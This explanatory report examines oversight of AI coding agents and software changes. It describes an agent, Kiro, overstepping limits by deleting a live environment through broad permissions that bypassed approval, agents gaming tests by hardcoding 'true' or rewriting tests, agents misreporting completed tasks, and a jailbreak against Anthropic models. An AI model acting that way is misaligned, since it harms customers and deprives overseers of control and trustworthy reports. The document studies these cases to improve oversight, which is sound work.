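In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Decoder recounts that, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a person's error in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool or by hand. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the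 involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon also said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected and gave it a way around that approval. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, though most engineers would probably have hesitated. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems.

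Amazon's retail website then had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The worst, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept shoppers from seeing prices or checking out. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, put the loss at 6.3 million orders. During an outage on 2 March, the checkout page had shown wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost another 120,000 orders. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, and the later one left this out.

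The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also disputed the causes of the incidents, saying that only one involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving an AI tool, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nonetheless presents the rule as Amazon's response and recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

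There is a good argument for the rule, whether or not Amazon adopted it. A junior engineer who submits an agent's work may be unable to judge it, and perhaps nobody else has read it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers did.

But the rule would have done little to prevent the incidents whose causes have been described. Kiro's permissions let it avoid the approvals that already applied. The engineer who trusted the wiki advice did not submit AI-written code, so the rule would have applied only if "AI-assisted" covered advice and the engineer mentioned it. According to the internal documents, the 5 March outage followed a change that someone deployed without using the formal documentation and approval process, so an added signature could have been skipped too.

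Requiring approval based on who wrote a change also becomes less selective as agents write more. If agents write 27 of every 100 changes, senior engineers have 27 to approve. At 80, they have to review most changes, and the "agent-written" label no longer singles out a risky minority. Engineers who want to avoid the wait have a reason not to disclose that they used an agent. If a senior engineer at the bank had asked the agent for fewer failed transfers, its change would have needed no extra signature, although the code would have been just as dangerous.

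The measure Amazon reportedly did introduce depends on which system is being changed. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. Two people had to review each change, engineers had to document it in an approval tool, and automated checks enforced the company's reliability rules. These requirements applied whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so the reports of the reset are compatible with Amazon's denial. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, as calling the aim "controlled friction". He also promised more durable safeguards, some rule-based and some using AI agents.

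### Older evidence on approval from outside the team

Companies asked managers and review boards to approve software changes long before coding agents existed. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that Google now runs. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that approval by a person or board outside the team was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process, performed better. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal external approval was associated with fewer failures.

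A likely reason is that outsiders know too little about the change, which was also the drawback of the independent authority proposed after the Columbia accident. But the findings are correlations in survey answers, and a company may create a review board because its software keeps failing. DORA's failure rate also counts a broken button the same as a lost payment, so an approval board could prevent a rare disaster without visibly changing the rate.

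DORA's 2025 report linked AI adoption to faster delivery but less stable software. This is a reason to want better controls, but it does not show that outside approval would provide them. *Accelerate* found no correlation between delivery performance and requiring approval only for high-risk changes. Such a policy may therefore do little to slow delivery, and the case for it depends on whether it directs human review to the changes where review prevents the most harm.

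### Sorting changes by the harm they could do

The veto formula shows why the size of the possible harm should matter. With the good reviewer and the other figures from the bank example, review pays for itself only if a harmful change costs more than about $250,000. A fault in payment authorisation easily costs more than that, but a fault in the page where staff book meeting rooms does not. Reviewing that page's code also leaves reviewers with less attention for the payment code.

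Several software companies already let some changes through without a person's approval. Meta's RADAR system merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). PyTorch, an open-source project for building AI models, has a version called GreenLight, in which an AI reviewer can approve changes from the project's own maintainers, so approval also depends partly on who wrote the change.

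According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated verification and AI review with risk-based human approval. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team tries to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or *reverts* (merged changes that someone later undoes).

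That is a sensible target when failures are frequent and do little harm, but it is unreliable when they are rare. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and one in a thousand is harmful. An average of 0.4 harmful changes a month get through with the good reviewer, and 1 without review. The team would have about a 67% chance of a month with no harmful change with the reviewer, and would still have a 37% chance if it abandoned review. A bank that waited for incidents to reveal the difference might lose a great deal of money first.

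Risk can instead determine the level of approval before the agent starts. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sets out an algorithm for doing this in regulated industries. It uses four facts about a task:

- whether a regulator classes the function as *strategic*, meaning that it requires human oversight
- whether the code affects customers directly, indirectly or not at all
- whether the bank could reverse the change without harming customers
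- whether the work involves personal data

The algorithm also uses a score for how confident the system is in these facts. It then goes through the following rules and stops at the first one that applies:

1. A strategic function goes to Tier 1.
2. Code that directly affects customers goes to Tier 2.
3. Code that indirectly affects customers goes to Tier 2 if it involves personal data or is irreversible.
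4. If confidence is below a set threshold, the task goes to Tier 1.
5. If the code is connected to a strategic function, the task goes to Tier 1 for a direct connection and Tier 2 for a longer chain.
6. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

In Tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code, and a person also authorises deployment. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves only the deployment. Kang calls this "human-over-the-loop", although a person who approves each deployment is in the loop in the usual sense. In Tier 3, the change goes live without anyone's approval, and software monitors for anomalies. The agent that wrote the code may not approve its deployment in any tier.

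This scheme handles the bank's transfer change well. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk, which Kang uses as the main test case, lists the approval of transfers as a strategic function. The change therefore goes to Tier 1, and the reviewer sees the plan to use the last known balance before the agent writes the forty lines that obscure it. But this depends on the bank having recorded the service as strategic, because the bank's request could have the same title as one of Kang's fictional Tier 3 tasks, which is to add retry logic to an internal system for building and testing software.

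### Where Kang's algorithm gives the wrong answer

Because of the order of the rules, a change can get less oversight when it is more exposed to customers. Suppose the authorisation service reads stored balances from a separate program, and an agent proposes to refresh them every ten minutes instead of every minute. If only internal systems use that program, the task matches none of the first four rules. It matches the fifth, because it connects directly to a strategic function, and goes to Tier 1. If the bank's app also shows the stored balance to customers, the task matches the second rule and goes to Tier 2, which involves less oversight.

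| Proposed change at the bank | Rule that decides | Tier | What a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the last known balance when the balance system is slow | Strategic function | 1 | The approach and the deployment |
| Refresh stored balances less often; only internal systems use them | Direct connection to a strategic function | 1 | The approach and the deployment |
| The same change, when the app also shows the balances | Directly affects customers | 2 | The deployment |
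| Permanently delete old customer records from an internal archive | None of the first five | 3 | Nothing |

Uncertainty has the same effect. When the system is unsure whether a task is strategic, the fourth rule sends an internal task to Tier 1, but the second rule assigns a customer-facing task to a tier before the confidence score is considered. Yet Kang claims that raising any of the risks never lowers the level of oversight, and that low confidence always leads to Tier 1. The argument for the first claim wrongly assumes that the rules run from the strictest tier to the most lenient, when two rules that can assign Tier 1 come after the rules for Tier 2.

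The difference between the tiers is serious for the stored balances, because a Tier 2 reviewer sees finished code that has passed its tests, and the fault is in the idea behind the code.

Another gap in the algorithm can let an agent delete old records without anyone's approval. The deletion is irreversible and involves personal data, but the algorithm considers those facts only when code affects customers indirectly. If the archive is internal and unconnected to any strategic function, and the system is confident of this, the task falls into Tier 3, even though Kang describes that tier as being for tasks whose risks are all low.

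Both problems have simple remedies. The algorithm could run every check and apply the strictest tier any of them gives, so that one risk could not hide another. Another rule could keep irreversible changes and changes to personal data out of Tier 3. Neither remedy helps when the algorithm treats a wrong fact as certain, a weakness Kang acknowledges. As with NASA's anomalies, the team that wants the release should not supply the facts the algorithm relies on.

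Kang would also let a type of task move to a more lenient tier after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, if compliance staff agree and reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes. Twenty is a small number, since even if one deployment in thirty were harmful, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in twenty. The rejection rate can also mislead, because a tired reviewer who approves everything would meet the limit, while the good reviewer in the bank example, who refuses just over 5% of changes, would not. Kang lists fatigue as a threat and suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers alter the work, which would help show whether a low rejection rate reflects safe changes or inattentive approval.

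Kang's estimate that the framework keeps 84–97% of the speed of unrestricted coding comes from a model and uses no data from a working system. The central figure of 91% assumes that 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 and keep 55%. Kang takes the weighted average of these speeds, but if the tasks are of similar size, averaging the time they take would be more accurate and gives about 88%. The mix of work makes a bigger difference. A team that works only on payment authorisation would have every task in Tier 1 and, on Kang's assumptions, would keep 55% of its speed.

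### Approving the rules in advance

Classifying changes one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it turns away mostly students, even though the leader regards supervising them as an important duty. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and looking for patterns afterwards would be too late to help the students it had already turned away.

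Baum and colleagues propose exercising more of the oversight before the agent acts. They distinguish between the reasons close to an action and the broader plans and values behind it. A self-driving car may brake and merge for good immediate reasons while ignoring its owner's wish to arrive safely instead of quickly. Similarly, the bank's agent had a good immediate reason to avoid a failed transfer, but nobody had told it about the broader aim of never sending more money than an account contains. A human colleague might have learned that aim from training or conversation, but somebody has to write it down for an agent.

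They call the written result a *normative agenda*, a statement of the conditions under which a person delegates work to an agent. The agent must be able to follow it, and the person must be able to revise it and check the agent's conduct against it. The bank might fill in its four kinds of content as follows.

| Content | What it settles | Possible entry at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Reduce failed transfers, but never by accepting one that the account cannot cover |
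| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do or use | The agent may edit the retry code but not the transfer limits |
| Considerations | The values and duties that apply when no rule settles the case | A customer can repeat a failed transfer, but the bank may be unable to recover money it has sent |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must stop and hand the decision to a person | A change affects which data the authorisation service relies on |

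The escalation triggers connect the advance rules to ordinary approval. They can be set off by uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or gradual drift across many actions. The bank's trigger would also catch the two harmless-looking changes described earlier, which together let the authorisation code rely on a stored balance, because the second affects data used to make a decision.

Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make an agent follow the agenda. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build limits into its decision process, or restrict it from outside, for example with an isolated environment and monitors that trigger a handover. People then repeatedly inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda. They can also test a draft agenda on simulated work before using it on live systems.

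The approach can fail in specification, translation, compliance or inspection. At the bank, specification would fail if the agenda omitted out-of-date balances. Translation would fail if the agenda prohibited them but the software enforced the prohibition in only one file. Compliance would fail if an agent received the right rule and broke it, and inspection would fail if no inspector noticed. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents in which some reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Inspectors at the bank should therefore check actual transfers as well as the agent's account of its work.

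Rules set in advance make good use of human judgement because a risk officer can spend a week on a principle that applies to thousands of changes, without having to spot violations in code. The officer cannot foresee everything, so Baum and colleagues expect inspection to reveal what is missing from the agenda. That is acceptable if a missing rule leads only to an awkward apology to a student, but a bank may discover a missing rule for transfers by losing the money. Triggers are also hard to set. Overly sensitive ones bring back the stream of requests that wears reviewers down, while weak ones leave the agent to act alone in a case nobody considered.

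Advance approval still needs someone who can refuse. Baum and colleagues hold that people should postpone using an agent if they cannot check its actions against the agenda, or if revisions do not reliably take effect. They also make the person who sets the agenda answerable for it, which they distinguish from blame. If harm follows, that person must explain and justify the agenda, even when they were not at fault. But a risk officer who writes the rules and cannot postpone the deployment would have to answer for a risk that somebody else chose to take.

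### Shipping code that nobody has read

Some teams have given up human approval of code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer, describes a three-person team that forbids people to write or review code. StrongDM makes software that controls who can access a company's systems, so a fault could let in an intruder. A team at OpenAI has also built a product without manually written code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that the product had daily users inside the company and some outside testers, and estimates that building it took a tenth of the usual time. According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, that team also did without human code review.

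StrongDM's team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Its agents sometimes passed a narrow test by writing code that simply returned "true". In a program that checks permissions, such code could approve every request and still pass a test that tried only authorised users. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user does from beginning to end, and often kept them where the coding agents could not see them. An AI model judges the results. The team measures *satisfaction*, the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run the scenarios safely, agents built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations and simulate failures that would be unsafe to cause in the real services. Willison,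 who visited the team, compares the method to hiring an aggressive outside testing team (*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, 2026).

This could be better than a human reviewer at catching the bank's fault. The bank could build a deliberately slow imitation of its balance system and have thousands of simulated customers empty their accounts and try to send the money again. The test could expose the fault without anyone noticing the dangerous line. But an imitation based on a service's public documentation may lack a quirk that the documentation omits, and a person or an agent has to think of testing a customer who has just emptied an account.

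A satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault in an average. In the earlier example, the new code wrongly accepts one transfer in a thousand. If the scenarios matched real traffic, the software would score 99.9%, and at full release it would make 60 bad transfers an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of bad transfers is below one in a million, the bank would need about 3 million runs without a failure, which would take 25 days at 5,000 runs an hour. For high-stakes software, it makes more sense to define some outcomes that must never occur and test for each directly than to rely on a high overall score.

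Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that when AI both writes and judges code, the builder and the inspector may share blind spots. Two AI reviewers that each catch 90% of faults will together catch 99% if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same faults. Models from different companies may differ more in what they miss, but they could still accept the same plausible mistake in the original request. AI reviewers do have advantages over people, including stamina. InfoQ reports that one pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

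McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents, so StrongDM's account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the result is. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, which would pay for ten human reviews at the $100 each assumed in the bank example. Willison doubts that many businesses could afford the resulting $20,000 or so a month per engineer.

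Responsibility is also harder to establish. The Stanford article points out that if the software fails, no person will have read the code, written the test that passed it or built the imitation service used in the test. It also warns that people who stop reading code may lose the skill to find out what went wrong. StrongDM's engineers know the scenarios, so they might still understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, but only for behaviour the scenarios cover.

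### What a proof cannot decide

A *machine-checked proof* shows that code meets a requirement for every possible input, whereas tests check only a sample. Someone first states the requirement in a formal language. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets it, and a separate program checks each step. If the checker is sound, a proof it accepts is valid no matter who wrote it, even a careless or dishonest agent. A reviewer would no longer have to search the code for violations of that requirement.

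*Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes how AWS combines AI with *automated reasoning* to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software. Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out what a program can do. To replace review, though, a method must also show that no fault of a given kind remains.

Suppose the bank asks for a proof that its service accepts a transfer only if the balance covers the amount. If "balance" means the last balance the service received, the proof succeeds despite the fault in the code. If it means the money in the account at that moment, the proof fails, and the bank finds the fault before release without anyone having read the forty lines. The checker cannot determine which meaning the bank should have chosen. The stricter meaning also forces the service to turn down some valid transfers whenever the balance system is slow, and whether to accept that is a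 decision about customers and money.

People therefore still have to decide whether the specification is right, even if software does every check on the code. StrongDM's engineers write the specifications and choose the scenarios, and Lopopolo describes the division of work at OpenAI as "Humans steer. Agents execute." But companies may be paying less attention to this decision than they used to. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers once filtered requests carefully because engineers' time was expensive, and that this filtering has stopped. The bank's request for fewer failed transfers could now reach an agent within minutes.

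Approving a specification can also be hard. The assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues were small specifications, and programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect ones. A bank that moves its human approval from code to specifications should test the approvers in the same way, by planting a faulty requirement and seeing who objects. In the meantime, it should keep reviewing the riskiest changes. Anthropic, whose classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. For the transfer service, a payments specialist could approve the rule for a missing balance and an engineer could check how the code applies it, with either able to stop the release.

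## Stopping software that is already running

Refusing releases cannot prevent every failure. The good reviewer in the bank example misses 40% of harmful changes, and a one-hour trial on 1% of customers has a better-than-even chance of showing nothing wrong. Some failures also don't come from a release that anyone could have refused. A program can misbehave because a system it depends on has changed, or because code that nobody has used for years starts running again. An agent with access to live systems can do damage with a single command, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS. The authority to halt software therefore has to cover running software too, and whoever holds it has to weigh the harm that stopping can cause against the harm that grows while they wait.

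### From the alarm to the restart

The damage a fault does depends on how long people take to detect it, decide to act and stop the software. At full release, the bank's new transfer rule accepts about one bad transfer a minute. Suppose the on-call engineer needs fifteen minutes to notice the pattern, ten to get a manager's agreement and five to switch the rule off. An instant switch would prevent only five bad transfers. Letting the engineer act without the manager would prevent ten, and an automated check that compared each accepted transfer with the balance that arrived moments later could prevent nearly fifteen.

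The engineer can choose among several technical means, which differ in how much they stop.

| Means | What it does at the bank | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Feature switch | Turns off the use of the last known balance and leaves the rest of the service running | Bad transfers already accepted |
| Rollback | Restores the previous version of the service | Records the new version wrote, which the old one may misread |
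| Revoked credentials | Cancels the passwords or digital keys that let an agent or program reach accounts and files | Instructions that other systems have already received |
| Shutdown | Stops the whole service | Customers who cannot send money |

A feature switch disturbs the fewest customers, but the engineer has to know which feature is at fault. If nobody knows, it may be better to shut the service down before looking for the cause.

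A stopped system also has to reach a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm, and switching everything off does not always achieve that. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where a sudden loss of power can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. In July 2013, a railway engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The handbrakes alone could not hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions required. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

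If a bank's payment software stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the money is in neither. A safe stop would finish or cancel such transfers, decline new ones with a clear message, and leave the fraud checks running.

Rollback cannot restore deleted data or return money already sent. If an agent deletes customer records at 3 p.m. and the last backup dates from midnight, restoring the backup still loses fifteen hours of changes. Delaying an irreversible step gives engineers time to stop it. The bank, for example, could wait 45 minutes before sending the money for any transfer accepted under the new rule. An engineer who found the fault within 30 minutes could then cancel all the bad transfers, but customers' payments would be slower.

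Restarting the software needs a separate decision, because the fault may still be there. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. As Perez describes, the regulator set no date for the aircraft's return and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each plane needed before flying again. The bank could likewise require a test with newly emptied accounts before turning its rule back on. It would also have to check the transfers in the queue, since customers may have sent the same payment again by another route.

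### Four questions about a stop

Perez argues that much of the difficulty of stopping a system lies in deciding who may stop it and when, though talk of a "kill switch" makes it sound like an engineering problem. Perez's four questions about any means of stopping a system are easy to answer for an escalator but harder for the bank's transfer service.

| Question | Escalator | The bank's transfer service |
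|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The whole machine, at once | One feature, one version, an agent's access or the whole service |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | The on-call engineer, if the bank has given that person the authority |
| On what evidence? | A danger that anyone can see | Error rates, complaints or a mismatch between transfers and balances |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Everybody's | Engineers', payments specialists' and perhaps customers' |

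Good answers do not guarantee that anyone acts, as Steven McCluskey's death on the escalator near Boston showed. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority as saying "anyone can stop an escalator" in an emergency. Two riders briefly pulled at him, then moved on without pressing the stop button. According to Perez, the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

The authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and WHDH (2026) reported that the person ahead hit the emergency stop. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but so may the publicity about McCluskey's death or someone being one step away. A software company can take the inexpensive precaution of having on-call staff practise stopping a service, so that nobody uses the control for the first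 time in an emergency.

The person who sees the danger may also lack the authority to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The bank could similarly let its complaints staff recommend a shutdown, since they may hear about duplicate payments before the problem shows up on any graph. They could demand an immediate answer from the on-call engineer without needing access to the controls.

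### What stopped AI systems, and what was missing

In Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, about 80% of the 1,213 retained incidents involved no stop. The analysis also shows what stopped the others and what was missing where nothing did. It leaves out 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 incidents and fixed them before two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, applied them to the remaining 1,400 without access to each other's answers. Perez set the procedure for resolving disagreements after looking at those in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying it to the full set.

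Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, and a car crash may be over before anyone can act. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that 972 dangerous systems kept running for long.

Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The other 209 required an institution to make a decision. Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 76 incidents, government agencies ordered a halt in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34.

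In 506 (80%) of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, Perez judged that the means already existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it. In the other 126, the technology did not yet exist. The split depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
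| Economic | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical | 64 | 20% | 80% |

Authority was the missing element in 87% of these cases for systems that did not act by themselves, but in only 14% of the 35 incidents involving agents. Technology was missing in 30 of the agent incidents. Those 30 involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system, so the evidence that agents lack a working stop includes very few cases that resemble a coding agent at a bank.

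The figures also depend on difficult judgements. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but they gave the same answer about whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 hard or important incidents on which the models matched and changed the classification of five. The coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, and Perez acknowledges that another researcher might classify many of them as technical. The gap between physical and other harms is large enough that it would remain despite considerable error, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

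### Knight Capital and a rollback that made things worse

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

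Knight had written new code for a trading programme that began that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the feature. When Knight installed the new code in late July 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

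When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million.

Knight had installed the new code in stages, which normally limits the damage from a fault. But the trading programme that used the code did not begin until 1 August, so Knight could not learn from the early stages how the servers would handle the new orders. Any trial release that does not run the risky part of a change has the same weakness.

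Before trading opened at 9:30 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails, starting at about 8:01, that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Perez describes a deadly case of missed warnings at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014. Operators saw pressure alarms but blamed a familiar problem with condensed water, and a gas release killed four workers. To detect a failure, staff therefore need a signal that they will read and can distinguish from routine noise.

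After trading opened, senior staff could see a large position building in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At the average rate of growth, they would have passed the limit in under a second, too fast for a person to respond. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build such a control.

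Staff instead looked for the cause while the program stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Rolling back is safe only if the old version is safe under current conditions, and here it was not.

The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would have left customers' orders waiting, which matters to a broker, but the harm was probably small compared with losing $10 million a minute. A written rule could have required staff to disconnect first if positions passed a set limit, and to diagnose the fault afterward. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

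### The CrowdStrike update that customers could not hold back

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and many of them crashed. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports disruption at hospitals and airlines and cites Microsoft's estimate of about 8.5 million affected devices. That averages roughly 109,000 devices for each minute the update was available.

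The fault occurred because the update instructed Falcon to examine a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field and so never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that an automated validator also passed the update because it expected 21 inputs.

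CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run the latest version of Falcon's main program or stay one or two versions behind, but they had no such choice over the separate rapid updates that carried instructions for spotting new attacks. The faulty file was part of one of these rapid updates. A hospital that deliberately stayed a version behind could still receive it, although versions older than 7.11, released that February, were unaffected.

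CrowdStrike classed these updates as configuration data, not code, and released them without the staged rollout it used for the main program. But a configuration file can crash a computer if the program reading it has a fault. When deciding which changes need approval, organisations should therefore consider what a change can do on a live machine, whatever its file type.

CrowdStrike's quick reversal protected computers that had not yet connected, but did much less for those already stuck crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's driver loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could fail before anyone could use it normally. The number of connected Windows machines did not return to about 99% of its pre-update level until 29 July. A control that relies on the affected machine working may be useless after a crash.

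CrowdStrike later let customers choose when and where to install the rapid updates. It also began releasing them in stages, with monitoring between stages. If the faulty update had reached 1% of the affected computers before someone stopped it, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Customers who use their veto to delay rapid updates are exposed for longer to the new attacks those updates are meant to detect. Few customers could have found the mismatch by inspecting the file. Their new control is most useful for staggering updates. A hospital can keep its emergency department a few hours behind its offices, so that a bad update causes problems first where they are less dangerous. The staged rollout helps customers who never change the default settings.

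### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either without a licence, and the company withdrew both for all users.

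*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than half a dozen people. Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed just after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline. S&P Global reported that Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, later declined at a House hearing to confirm or deny a newspaper's account of Jassy's role.

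Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, but Anthropic disputed the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

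If those tests are right, withdrawing the two models did little to keep this ability from attackers. But most of the public evidence comes from the company that wanted the models restored, and the government has not published its own. Officials may also have had wider concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release, and that officials distrusted Anthropic's growing list of Mythos users.

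The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those Anthropic employed, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. It could do this within hours because people used the models through its servers. If it had published the models for download, it could not have recalled the copies.

The government's authority was also in doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to use export law against remote access to a model, and notes that a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive. Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool" for restricting such access. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical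 facts.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes a letter in which Lutnick credits Anthropic with agreeing to "proactively detect and address security risks".

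Like the 737 MAX's return to service, the restart followed a repair and a test. But the aviation regulator had published the corrections each aircraft needed, whereas Anthropic and the government negotiated the terms. As a continuing side effect of the repair, the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

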